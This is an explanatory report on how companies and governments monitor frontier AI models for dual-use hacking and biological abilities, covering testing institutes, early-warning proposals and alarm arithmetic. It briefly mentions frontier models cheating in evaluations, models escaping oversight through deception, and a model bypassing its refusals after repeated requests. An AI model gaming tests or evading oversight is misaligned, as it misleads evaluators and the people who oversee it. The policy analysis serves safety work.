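# Monitoring Advanced AI for Dual-Use Risks: Early Warning by Companies and Governments

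## What dual-use monitoring is and who does it

Dual-use monitoring means testing and watching advanced AI systems for abilities that can serve both defence and attack. The clearest example is finding flaws in software. A model that finds a flaw in a program's source code helps the maintainer write a fix, and it equally helps an intruder write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in). Both do the same work until the flaw is found, and their requests to the model often look the same.

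In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back part of the release of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which reported the delay, noted that such models could greatly help both defenders and hackers.

Companies and governments look for such abilities to get early warning, which means evidence of a dangerous ability or use that reaches people who can act on it before serious harm occurs. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because new abilities tend to appear in them first.

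### What counts as a dual-use capability

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that can do serious harm or serve defence and research. In export control, "dual-use" refers more narrowly to goods with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples.

The best-known legal definition stood in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and which the Federal Register printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Strictly, the order defined a type of model, the "dual-use foundation model". This was a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks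 posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

- Weapons of mass destruction: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Cyberattack: enabling powerful offensive operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws across a wide range of targets.
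- Evasion of human control: escaping oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which are measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. This was sensible because safeguards can fail, and people preparing defenses against an attack need to know what the model could do without them.

Experts in AI governance nonetheless found the definition too vague, and several raised the complaint independently. It set no numerical thresholds for "substantially", "powerful" or "serious". A company that cannot tell whether a test result counts may report everything to avoid liability, which would overwhelm the officials who read the reports. Or it may report nothing, if it fears that a borderline report falls outside whatever legal protection reporting brings. The definition also listed only harms and left out the defensive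 uses that "dual-use" also covers.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Its nearest successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, is narrower because it selects models only by their hacking ability, measured against a classified benchmark. Biology and chemistry nevertheless remain on the US government's testing list. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the main US testing body, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priority risks. It does not include evasion of human control among its examples.

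### Four things to watch

"Monitoring AI" can mean any of four activities, and a reassuring result from one may provide very little information about the others.

Most published results concern what a model can do. In July 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, and the benchmark records how far it gets. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest model of its type. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code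 on the target. The leading models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

Testers can also check how well a model's safeguards work, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the safeguards let the model help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of comparable American models. But the safeguards seemed harder to bypass with crafted prompts, known as jailbreaking, than those of other Chinese models CAISI had examined.

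Laboratory tests cannot show how people actually use a model. Suppose one account asks a model for help breaking into a string of unrelated companies. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can scan the traffic with classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests), notice the pattern and ban the account. The developer can do this only if it controls access to the model, a condition that UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stresses.

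Finally, monitoring covers what a model does unprompted. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found frontier models cheating in its evaluations, which means getting a score by a route the testers did not intend. Cheating is a warning sign in itself, and it can also spoil the measurement of ability, because a score obtained that way does not show that the model has the skill being tested.

Confusing these activities leads people to misread test scores. In the Kimi K3 comparison, for example, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to see the models' full ability. The American scores therefore measure what someone who got past those safeguards could do with the models, which is more than an ordinary customer could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

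### Who watches, and what each can see

Developers have the fullest and earliest view of their own models. They have access to a model during training, can test undisclosed versions, and have records of its use if they run it themselves. But they don't have this view of their rivals' models, and they have a commercial interest in what monitoring finds. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued in 2023 that AI companies should not "mark their own homework", and that argument is the rationale for the government institutes.

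AISI was the earliest of these. It grew out of a British government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It tests leading systems before their public release, under agreements with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its particular strength is a long run of comparable results. It has tracked AI systems' hacking ability since 2023, so it can tell a sudden jump from steady improvement. It has also tested AI companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them.

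CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets CAISI compare unreleased models from competing companies, which no single company can do. It has to assess dangers while also guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", as covered in TechSpot's *Trump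 unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Most of the events of 2026 happened under the older name.

Intelligence and cyber agencies know which foreign groups are attacking whom, what methods they use, and where the government's own networks are weak, none of which a tester can learn from a model. In the United States, the main agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Both belong to TRAINS, a joint taskforce led by CAISI and described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce also includes the National Institutes of Health and ten Energy Department national laboratories. The laboratories matter because judging whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct takes knowledge that is mostly secret. Under the June 2026 order, published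 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those with enough hacking ability to fall under the order.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, know which customers are running large workloads, and they can keep records and cut a customer off. They can do this even when the customer is running a downloaded model that its developer can no longer monitor. However, they usually do not know what the rented machines are doing, and a customer with enough hardware of its own does not need a cloud provider.

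Outside researchers normally get a model only once it is public, but they can publish without asking anyone. They also build some of the tests, such as ExploitBench, which comes from Carnegie Mellon University. They can work quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that by 25 June two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested it and found it level with leading American models at investigating intrusions and finding flaws. CAISI published its findings on 17 July and put the model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. The firms' earlier findings were more alarming than CAISI's. They used different tests, so both may be right, but a government that had acted on the first report alone would have had less complete information.

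### Open-weight models

Much of this monitoring depends on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives customers access through an interface it controls, while anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model.

UK AISI lists several good reasons to publish model weights: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, pay only for computing, and rely on a version that no company can alter or withdraw. Some safety research, including AISI's own, needs direct access to the weights.

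Once people have downloaded a model onto their own machines, its developer cannot see what they ask it, ban them, fix a weak safeguard or take the model back. The downloaded model should still have its training to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

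An open-weight developer can therefore act only before release, and two Chinese companies tried different approaches in 2026. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks of access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It's unclear how long such a reduction lasts once a skilled user starts retraining the model to restore the ability.

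### Timeline

- November 2023: Britain launches AISI on the 2nd, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced; the United States founds its own institute the same month.
- August 2024: The US institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, a date that MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* gives.
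- November 2024: The US institute sets up the TRAINS taskforce.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US Commerce Department turns its institute into CAISI.
- April 2026: AISI sees some of its largest recorded jumps in hacking ability, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
- May 2026: CAISI signs agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
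- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on the 2nd.
- June 2026: The US government makes Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- July 2026: AISI and CAISI publish their test of Kimi K3, four days before the date set for releasing its weights.
- August 2026: Z.ai announces its two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights.
- September 2026: Technology executives sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation, which Leong (2026) covers in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*.
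- October 2026: CAISI becomes CAISSI.
- December 2026: CAISSI is taking comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it; NIST has set a deadline of 22 February 2027.

### Two ways to fail

Monitoring fails most obviously when it misses a danger. Testers may not look for an ability, may fail to draw it out of the model, or may find it but not tell anyone who can act. Attackers then have the ability before defenders have prepared.

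The opposite failure is reactive overregulation, in which a government responds to an alarm by hastily adopting restrictions broader than the evidence warrants. Overregulating a dual-use capability directly harms security as well as business. A ban that stops intruders from using a model to find software flaws also stops maintainers from using it to fix them. Missing a danger makes overregulation more likely, because officials who learn of a capability from an attack have little time to work out a narrow response.

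Both worries shaped Executive Order 14409. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that President Trump postponed signing an earlier version amid concern about overregulation, and that the final version set the requested early access to developers' models at 30 days, down from 90 in drafts. A month later, the Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if the review was too short to identify risks or if major developers declined to take part.

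## How an early warning buys time

A warning about a dangerous capability is useful if defenders can act on it before attackers get the same capability. The lead time is the time from the warning until attackers can widely use the capability. Security specialists have dealt with a smaller version of this problem for decades, because defenders must try to fix every newly found software flaw before attackers exploit it. The main proposals for early warning about AI are adapted from the security specialists' method.

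### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use. If she publishes it at once, intruders can exploit it before anyone has written a fix. If she tells nobody, the hospitals stay exposed, and someone less scrupulous may find the same flaw. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), she instead tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and they publish the flaw and the fix together. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has arranged such disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

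CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into six phases:

1. Discovery: the researcher finds the flaw.
2. Reporting: she sends the details to the maker, or to a coordinator.
3. Validation and prioritisation: the recipient confirms that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. Remediation: the maker writes and tests a fix.
5. Public awareness: the participants publish the flaw and the fix.
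6. Deployment: the hospitals install the fix.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC helps when the maker does not reply, when researcher and maker disagree, or when the flaw affects many companies' products. It also sets a deadline. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It considers that deadline difficult for a large organisation to meet and sees no benefit in a shorter one. But it also rejects indefinite secrecy, because researchers who see no prospect of responsible disclosure often publish on their own to force the maker to act. CERT/CC publishes earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard. Before publishing, it tells trusted people who can help with a solution, including operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.

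Secrecy also becomes less reliable over time. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the NSA and partners in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, warns that attackers may discover the flaw independently during a long embargo, and that each additional person who knows about it could leak it. The guidance also recommends that companies offer researchers "safe harbor", a written promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Without that promise, a researcher who has found something serious may decide it is safer not to report it.

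### Applying the method to AI

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, June 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a similar process for dual-use capabilities, with three roles. Finders, who may be company staff, government testers, contractors or independent researchers, notice the capability. A coordinator receives the reports, sorts them and passes them on. Defenders are the agencies, companies and others who can reduce the harm.

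The comparison with software flaws is imperfect because users can remove a flaw from their machines by installing a fix, and no such fix exists for an AI capability. A developer can restrict its own model, but other developers will probably reach the same capability, and most of what needs strengthening, such as power-grid software or the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, belongs to other organizations. An AI warning therefore has to reach more people than a flaw report does, and they are harder to identify in advance. It also helps only while potential attackers either do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it.

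In one of the proposal's two hypothetical cases, a company testing a half-trained model finds that the model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The company tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws across several industries so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a model of similar ability and attacks, but achieves very little.

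The biological case starts with a specialised AI tool for designing proteins and other biological molecules. With each new version, a larger share of its virus designs looks workable. Academic researchers testing the tool before release find that some extra training could enable it to speed up weapons work and produce designs that DNA sellers' screening would miss. They tell the company, which may be legally required to tell the coordinator. If the company doesn't report the finding, the researchers can do so themselves. A working group led by the health or defence department confirms the finding in a government laboratory. Its members then press for tighter access to the tool, better screening of DNA orders and work on vaccines, knowing that many more groups could have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

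Both stories depend on a favourable assumption about how much time defenders have. The cyber defenders get a year, and the biological defenders get perhaps six months for work that is usually much slower than patching software. Neither story includes a false alarm.

In 2024 the United States could not have carried out either plan reliably. The proposal identified four gaps:

- Evaluation: Testers had no agreement on which abilities were dangerous enough to report, and they often could not use one company's test on another company's model.
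- Reporting: Companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Testers feared prosecution, since a person whose prompts led a model to work out nuclear secrets might be breaking the law by receiving them. Employees who wanted to warn the government had no specific legal protection, and independent researchers had no obvious office to contact.
- Coordination: Executive Order 14110 required companies to send certain test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. But BIS had neither the assignment nor the resources to distribute them across government.
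- Defence: Existing agencies dealt with biological and cyber threats, but none clearly owned the response to a model that deceived its operators or escaped their control.

Some of this has changed. Government testers have far more experience than they had in 2024, and the June 2026 order created a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. But President Trump ended mandatory reporting when he revoked the 2023 order, as Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned a new administration might. Hersman (2026) pointed out in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that biology still had no established channel between companies and government in July 2026.

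Companies also still have reason to fear liability. Hersman notes that a company can face civil or even criminal penalties for passing on findings that fall under export controls, so staying silent is safer. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write that executives who discover dangerous biological abilities in their company's next model may also hesitate to call Washington if the government has recently responded to warnings with crackdowns. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests exempting reports from freedom-of-information requests, protecting whistleblowers, and shielding companies from some antitrust and regulatory claims, as a 2015 law already does for information about cyber threats. These protections can make reporting legally safer, but they cannot reassure a company that expects to lose its product launch if it reports. That reassurance depends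 on how governments use the warnings they get.

### A lead-time example

The numbers here are illustrative. A developer first sees a dangerous hacking ability in week 0. Attackers will have an equivalent in week 20, perhaps because another company publishes an open-weight model that is just as capable. Defenders need 12 weeks to find the relevant flaws, write fixes and install them on the most important systems. Their margin is therefore:

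margin = 20 − week of notice − 12

If the developer tells them by week 8, they can finish on time. Telling them in week 2 leaves 6 weeks to spare, while telling them in week 10 leaves them 2 weeks short.

The developer's ten-week delay in the late case is not long by corporate standards. A company could easily spend that time repeating the test, arguing about the result and consulting lawyers. The proposal therefore favours reporting deadlines, which already exist in other fields. For example, a 2022 US law on critical infrastructure sets a 72-hour limit for reporting a cyber incident. But a deadline is harder to write for a capability, because an ability that improves a little with each version of a model has no obvious moment of discovery.

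Kraprayoon and colleagues recognised this problem. They wanted to start with a small "fire alarm" system that would respond to large jumps, and to add continuous monitoring once there was firmer evidence of danger. Continuous monitoring would let officials follow small improvements and start preparing before a model reached any particular threshold, but it would also cost more and require more from the companies.

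An earlier warning is only one way to increase the margin. Defenders gain as much from cutting their preparation from 12 weeks to 8 as from hearing 4 weeks sooner. They also gain 4 weeks if developers delay attackers by that long through better security or restricted access. But a leaked warning can shrink the margin. If the news helps a rival reach the capability 4 weeks earlier, the 6-week margin falls to 2 weeks.

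The attackers' arrival date is usually the most uncertain number. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). "Months" could mean 10 weeks or 40. In the example, if attackers arrive in week 14 instead of week 20, the whole margin disappears even when the developer gives notice in week 2.

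Defenders who get 2 weeks less warning than they need will still have protected most of their important systems, especially if they started with the ones whose failure would do the most harm. But some organizations always install patches late. A software company can publish a patch in days and still wait months for a hospital or water utility to install it, so an estimate of preparation time that stops when the patch is ready is too low.

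Vaccines, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to prepare than software patches. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that a few weeks may have been enough for the software companies that received Anthropic's Mythos model early, under its Project Glasswing, to patch their code. If preparation takes 52 weeks instead of 12 in the same calculation, defenders are 32 weeks short even if they are warned on the first day, so faster reporting cannot close the gap. Governments therefore have to begin biological defences before any model shows the capability, based on forecasts and gradual trends. A warning about a particular model can then help them decide which preparations to speed up.

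### A false-alarm example

An early result is more likely to be wrong. In another illustrative example, testers examine 40 models, 2 of which are dangerous. Their test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

On average, the test correctly flags 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 dangerous models and wrongly flags 38 × 0.1 = 3.8 harmless ones. Only 1.8 of the 5.6 expected alarms, or 32%, are correct, so about two in three alarms are false even though the test is 90% accurate. This happens because harmless models greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the dangerous models do.

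Now the testers give each flagged model a second test with the same error rates, and they raise an alarm only if the model fails both. If the two tests' errors are independent, an expected 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 dangerous models remain flagged, along with 3.8 × 0.1 = 0.38 harmless ones, so 81% of alarms are right. But the second test clears some dangerous models by mistake, which raises the expected number of misses from 0.2 to 0.38.

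The value of a second test depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the first test's. Two tests may share errors because they use similar tasks, or because the same team ran both and made the same mistake in setting up the model. A model that cheats on one test may also cheat on the other in the same way. If the second test repeats every verdict of the first, it adds no information, and 32% of the alarms are right, as before, although the testers now feel more confident. In a more realistic, intermediate case, the second test still catches 90% of the dangerous models but repeats half of the false alarms, and 46% of the alarms are right.

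Testers who worry more about misses can instead run both tests on all 40 models and raise an alarm for any model that either test flags. If the tests' errors are independent, this would miss 0.02 dangerous models on average, but it would wrongly flag more than 7 harmless ones.

| How testers raise an alarm | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Share right | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
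| One test | 1.8 | 3.8 | 32% | 0.2 |
| Both tests agree, errors independent | 1.62 | 0.38 | 81% | 0.38 |
| Both tests agree, half the false alarms repeat | 1.62 | 1.9 | 46% | 0.38 |
| Both tests agree, all errors shared | 1.8 | 3.8 | 32% | 0.2 |
| Either test flags the model, errors independent | 1.98 | 7.22 | 22% | 0.02 |

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how many models are dangerous. If 10 of the 40 were dangerous instead of 2, the first test would produce 9 right alarms and 3 wrong ones, so 75% would be right without a second test. As models become more capable, officials should find a first alarm more credible than they would have a few years earlier. In practice nobody knows how many models are dangerous, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who quotes a test's accuracy as the probability that a flagged model is dangerous.

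After one alarm, a government can usually arrange a second test while the developer limits the model to vetted users. This keeps most of the protection of banning every flagged model and avoids most of the mistaken bans. A flagged model has a 32% chance of being dangerous, so banning every one would stop about two harmless models for each dangerous one, and defenders would lose the use of all of them. If the only alternative were to do nothing, a ban would still be justified when banning a dangerous model prevents more than about twice the harm that banning a harmless one causes, as it clearly would for a biological weapon.

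Waiting for a second test to confirm a warning uses up lead time. If the test takes 3 weeks, the 6-week margin in the earlier example falls to 3. But defenders do not have to wait. A software maintainer can begin reviewing code after the first alarm and lose little if it turns out to be false. In the tests of GLM-5.2, the alarming results came first, and CAISI's less alarming ones followed about 3 weeks later.

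The case for restricting a model before checking the warning is strongest when there is no time left to check, or when the next step is irreversible, such as publishing the model's weights. A short delay before publishing weights may be sensible even when the evidence is too weak to justify suspending a closed model that thousands of customers already use.

### Who should receive the warning

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities that a government recipient of reports needs: information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. It is hard to find all four in one agency. CAISI understands the models, but it belongs to a standards agency with no regulatory powers. Intelligence agencies can keep secrets, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that these agencies lean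 towards central control and have little experience of regulating domestic companies.

#### A clearinghouse

Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted Congress to place the clearinghouse in BIS, mainly because BIS was already receiving companies' reports. BIS lost that advantage when the 2023 order was revoked. They also considered CISA, the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute. Companies might trust the institute more because it does not regulate them.

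The clearinghouse would pass each report to a working group for that type of danger, and a lead agency would take charge of the response. CISA would lead on hacking, for instance, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. If no existing agency covered a danger, the US AI Safety Institute would take it temporarily. Threats to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council. This arrangement would put specialists in charge, but if a danger crossed two fields, each agency could end up waiting for the other to act.

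Companies afraid of penalties might swamp the office with borderline results. The memo budgets $8 million a year for 15 staff and between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from 5 to 10 companies. At the upper end, each employee would receive a new report about every four working days, which is enough time to sort reports but rarely enough to verify them, so the working groups would have to do the verification. The proposal would reduce the load with standard forms, clear reporting thresholds, and faster handling of reports from finders with a good record. CISA already sorts software flaws into a few levels of urgency based on what the recipient should do next, and Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for AI capabilities. These measures won't help much if the thresholds are vague, and the evaluation gap makes clear thresholds hard to set.

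A central collection of dangerous findings would also be an attractive target for spies. The proposal would keep model designs, training data and training methods out of the reports so that a thief could not use them to copy the model. But the finding itself may be the most sensitive part, particularly if it explains how to get a model to do something dangerous. Sorting reports also means sharing them, and the suggested working group for biological weapons includes more than ten government offices. CISA's warning about embargoes with many participants applies to these offices as much as to software companies.

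Kolt and colleagues offer a partial alternative. Specialised agencies could receive reports directly, with cyber findings going to a cyber agency and biological findings to a biosecurity agency, so that one break-in would not expose everything. Developers would also share safety information with one another, but only those that contributed would receive any. But nobody would automatically see all the information, and a small company with a strange result would have to work out whom to tell.

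#### An AI Threat Fusion Center

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that AI companies know their models and intelligence agencies know the foreign threats, but neither can judge the danger well alone. Much of what the agencies know is too secret to send to a company. In July 2026 she proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, which would begin with biology and let people with security clearances from both sides work with the same information.

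The center would run classified tests of models, combine the results with intelligence, and give companies a regular way to report suspicious activity. It would also advise on whether publishing a particular dataset would help attackers. Hersman proposes a firewall to address the liability problem. The government could not use what companies shared for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and companies acting in good faith would get safe harbor. Companies would send evidence such as high-risk prompts and newly found capabilities, but not logs that identify users.

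This design handles secrecy better than an ordinary clearinghouse, but getting security clearances for company staff is slow. Hersman expects the cleared group to remain small and limited to US citizens, which would exclude many AI researchers. Others would receive less sensitive versions of the center's findings.

The proposal is less definite about who would act on a warning. The center would analyse threats and transmit warnings, but the proposal does not specify which agency would house it or name an official who must respond. If a company reports that its own model is dangerous, the appropriate response may be to restrict that model. The company may regard any compulsory restriction as punishment, so the rules would have to specify in advance which measures the firewall allows.

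#### A weekly risk council

In August 2026, a former head of CISA proposed a weekly council of technical leaders from the main American AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials in the essay *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). The council would review recent incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario.

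Of the three designs, this one assigns responsibility most clearly. The assessment would go to a single senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happened next and could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. The council would need no new agency or law. It is modeled on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA brought competing companies together to share threat information.

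The essay supports the idea with disasters that followed ignored warnings, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Fukushima nuclear accident. These cases show that institutions can overlook real signals, but not how often similar signals led to nothing, because few people remember those. A council that looks every week for the most dangerous plausible explanation will always find one, so it will behave more like the "either test" rule in the false-alarm example than the "both tests" rule. That is acceptable if the council usually responds by ordering another test, which costs little, but it would be a poor basis for weekly restrictions.

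Making an office responsible for a problem does not guarantee that it will be in charge during a crisis. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to oversee the executive branch's response to new cyber problems. Lawfare reported that when Mythos arrived in 2026, it was unclear whether that office was directing the government's response.

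## What tests of AI models show

Most early warnings about AI begin as a test score. To use a score as a warning, people first have to decide which tasks to set, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, what result would be alarming and how to respond to it. A poor decision on any of these can lead them to miss a real danger or report one that doesn't exist.

### From a score to a decision

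Testers choose tasks by working backwards from the harm they fear. Google DeepMind studied several high-impact cyberattacks, asked experts what resources each step had required, and looked for steps where AI could greatly reduce them. A test task then represents one of those steps, such as finding a flaw in a program or moving from one computer on a network to another.

Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They switch off the developer's filters where they can, give the model tools, and run it inside a "scaffold", software that lets it take many steps in a row. They also give it a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless, and an attacker more patient than the testers will then get more out of it than the test score suggested.

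A model's score on a test is usually its success rate over repeated attempts. The company compares the score with a capability threshold, a preset level of ability at which it has promised to act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies by the research non-profit METR, found that most of the policies use this approach.

The thresholds describe real-world harm, such as helping an amateur make a weapon. No test measures that directly, so someone has to judge whether a test score means the harm is possible. These assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", according to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision.

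### Where the companies draw the line

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The companies differ on how much hacking ability is too much and on what should happen when a model reaches that level.

Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the critical level for hacking if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It has set a tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for hacking.

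Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. The threshold is meant to give the company enough warning that no model passes the critical level unnoticed before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents.

After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, which usually means adding safeguards. If it judges that the model is still far from that level, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when the test was too easy and triggered the alert too soon, but it is also the simplest way to dismiss an inconvenient alert, and an outsider would struggle to tell which reason applied.

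Google also doesn't commit to telling anyone about an alert. It "aims" to inform governments once a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A government relying on this would not be told about a model that was approaching a critical level, or about one that had reached it with safeguards Google considered adequate.

OpenAI rates hacking ability as High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

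- It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

In practice, the High rating has served as an early level. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* noted that OpenAI had given the rating to GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models before any model came near Critical.

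Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as AI itself. None covers hacking, but Anthropic had still restricted its Mythos Preview model on safety grounds three months earlier. A company can act without a threshold, but outsiders then cannot predict when it will act or hold it to a promise.

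Anthropic has also weakened the commitments attached to its thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the original policy, the company would pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It also says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In exchange, it promises to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months.

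Google and Anthropic both consider competitors' models when making release decisions. Google may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if another public model is equally capable and less well protected. Anthropic can make a similar argument, but its board and an independent trust must approve the report if the argument plays a major role. This reasoning makes sense for each company separately, but it means that one careless release, particularly of an open-weight model, can lower the standard for everyone else.

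### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These were meant for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. It added classifiers to block dangerous requests about such weapons and tightened security around the model's weights.

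OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It turned on the safeguards for that level even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

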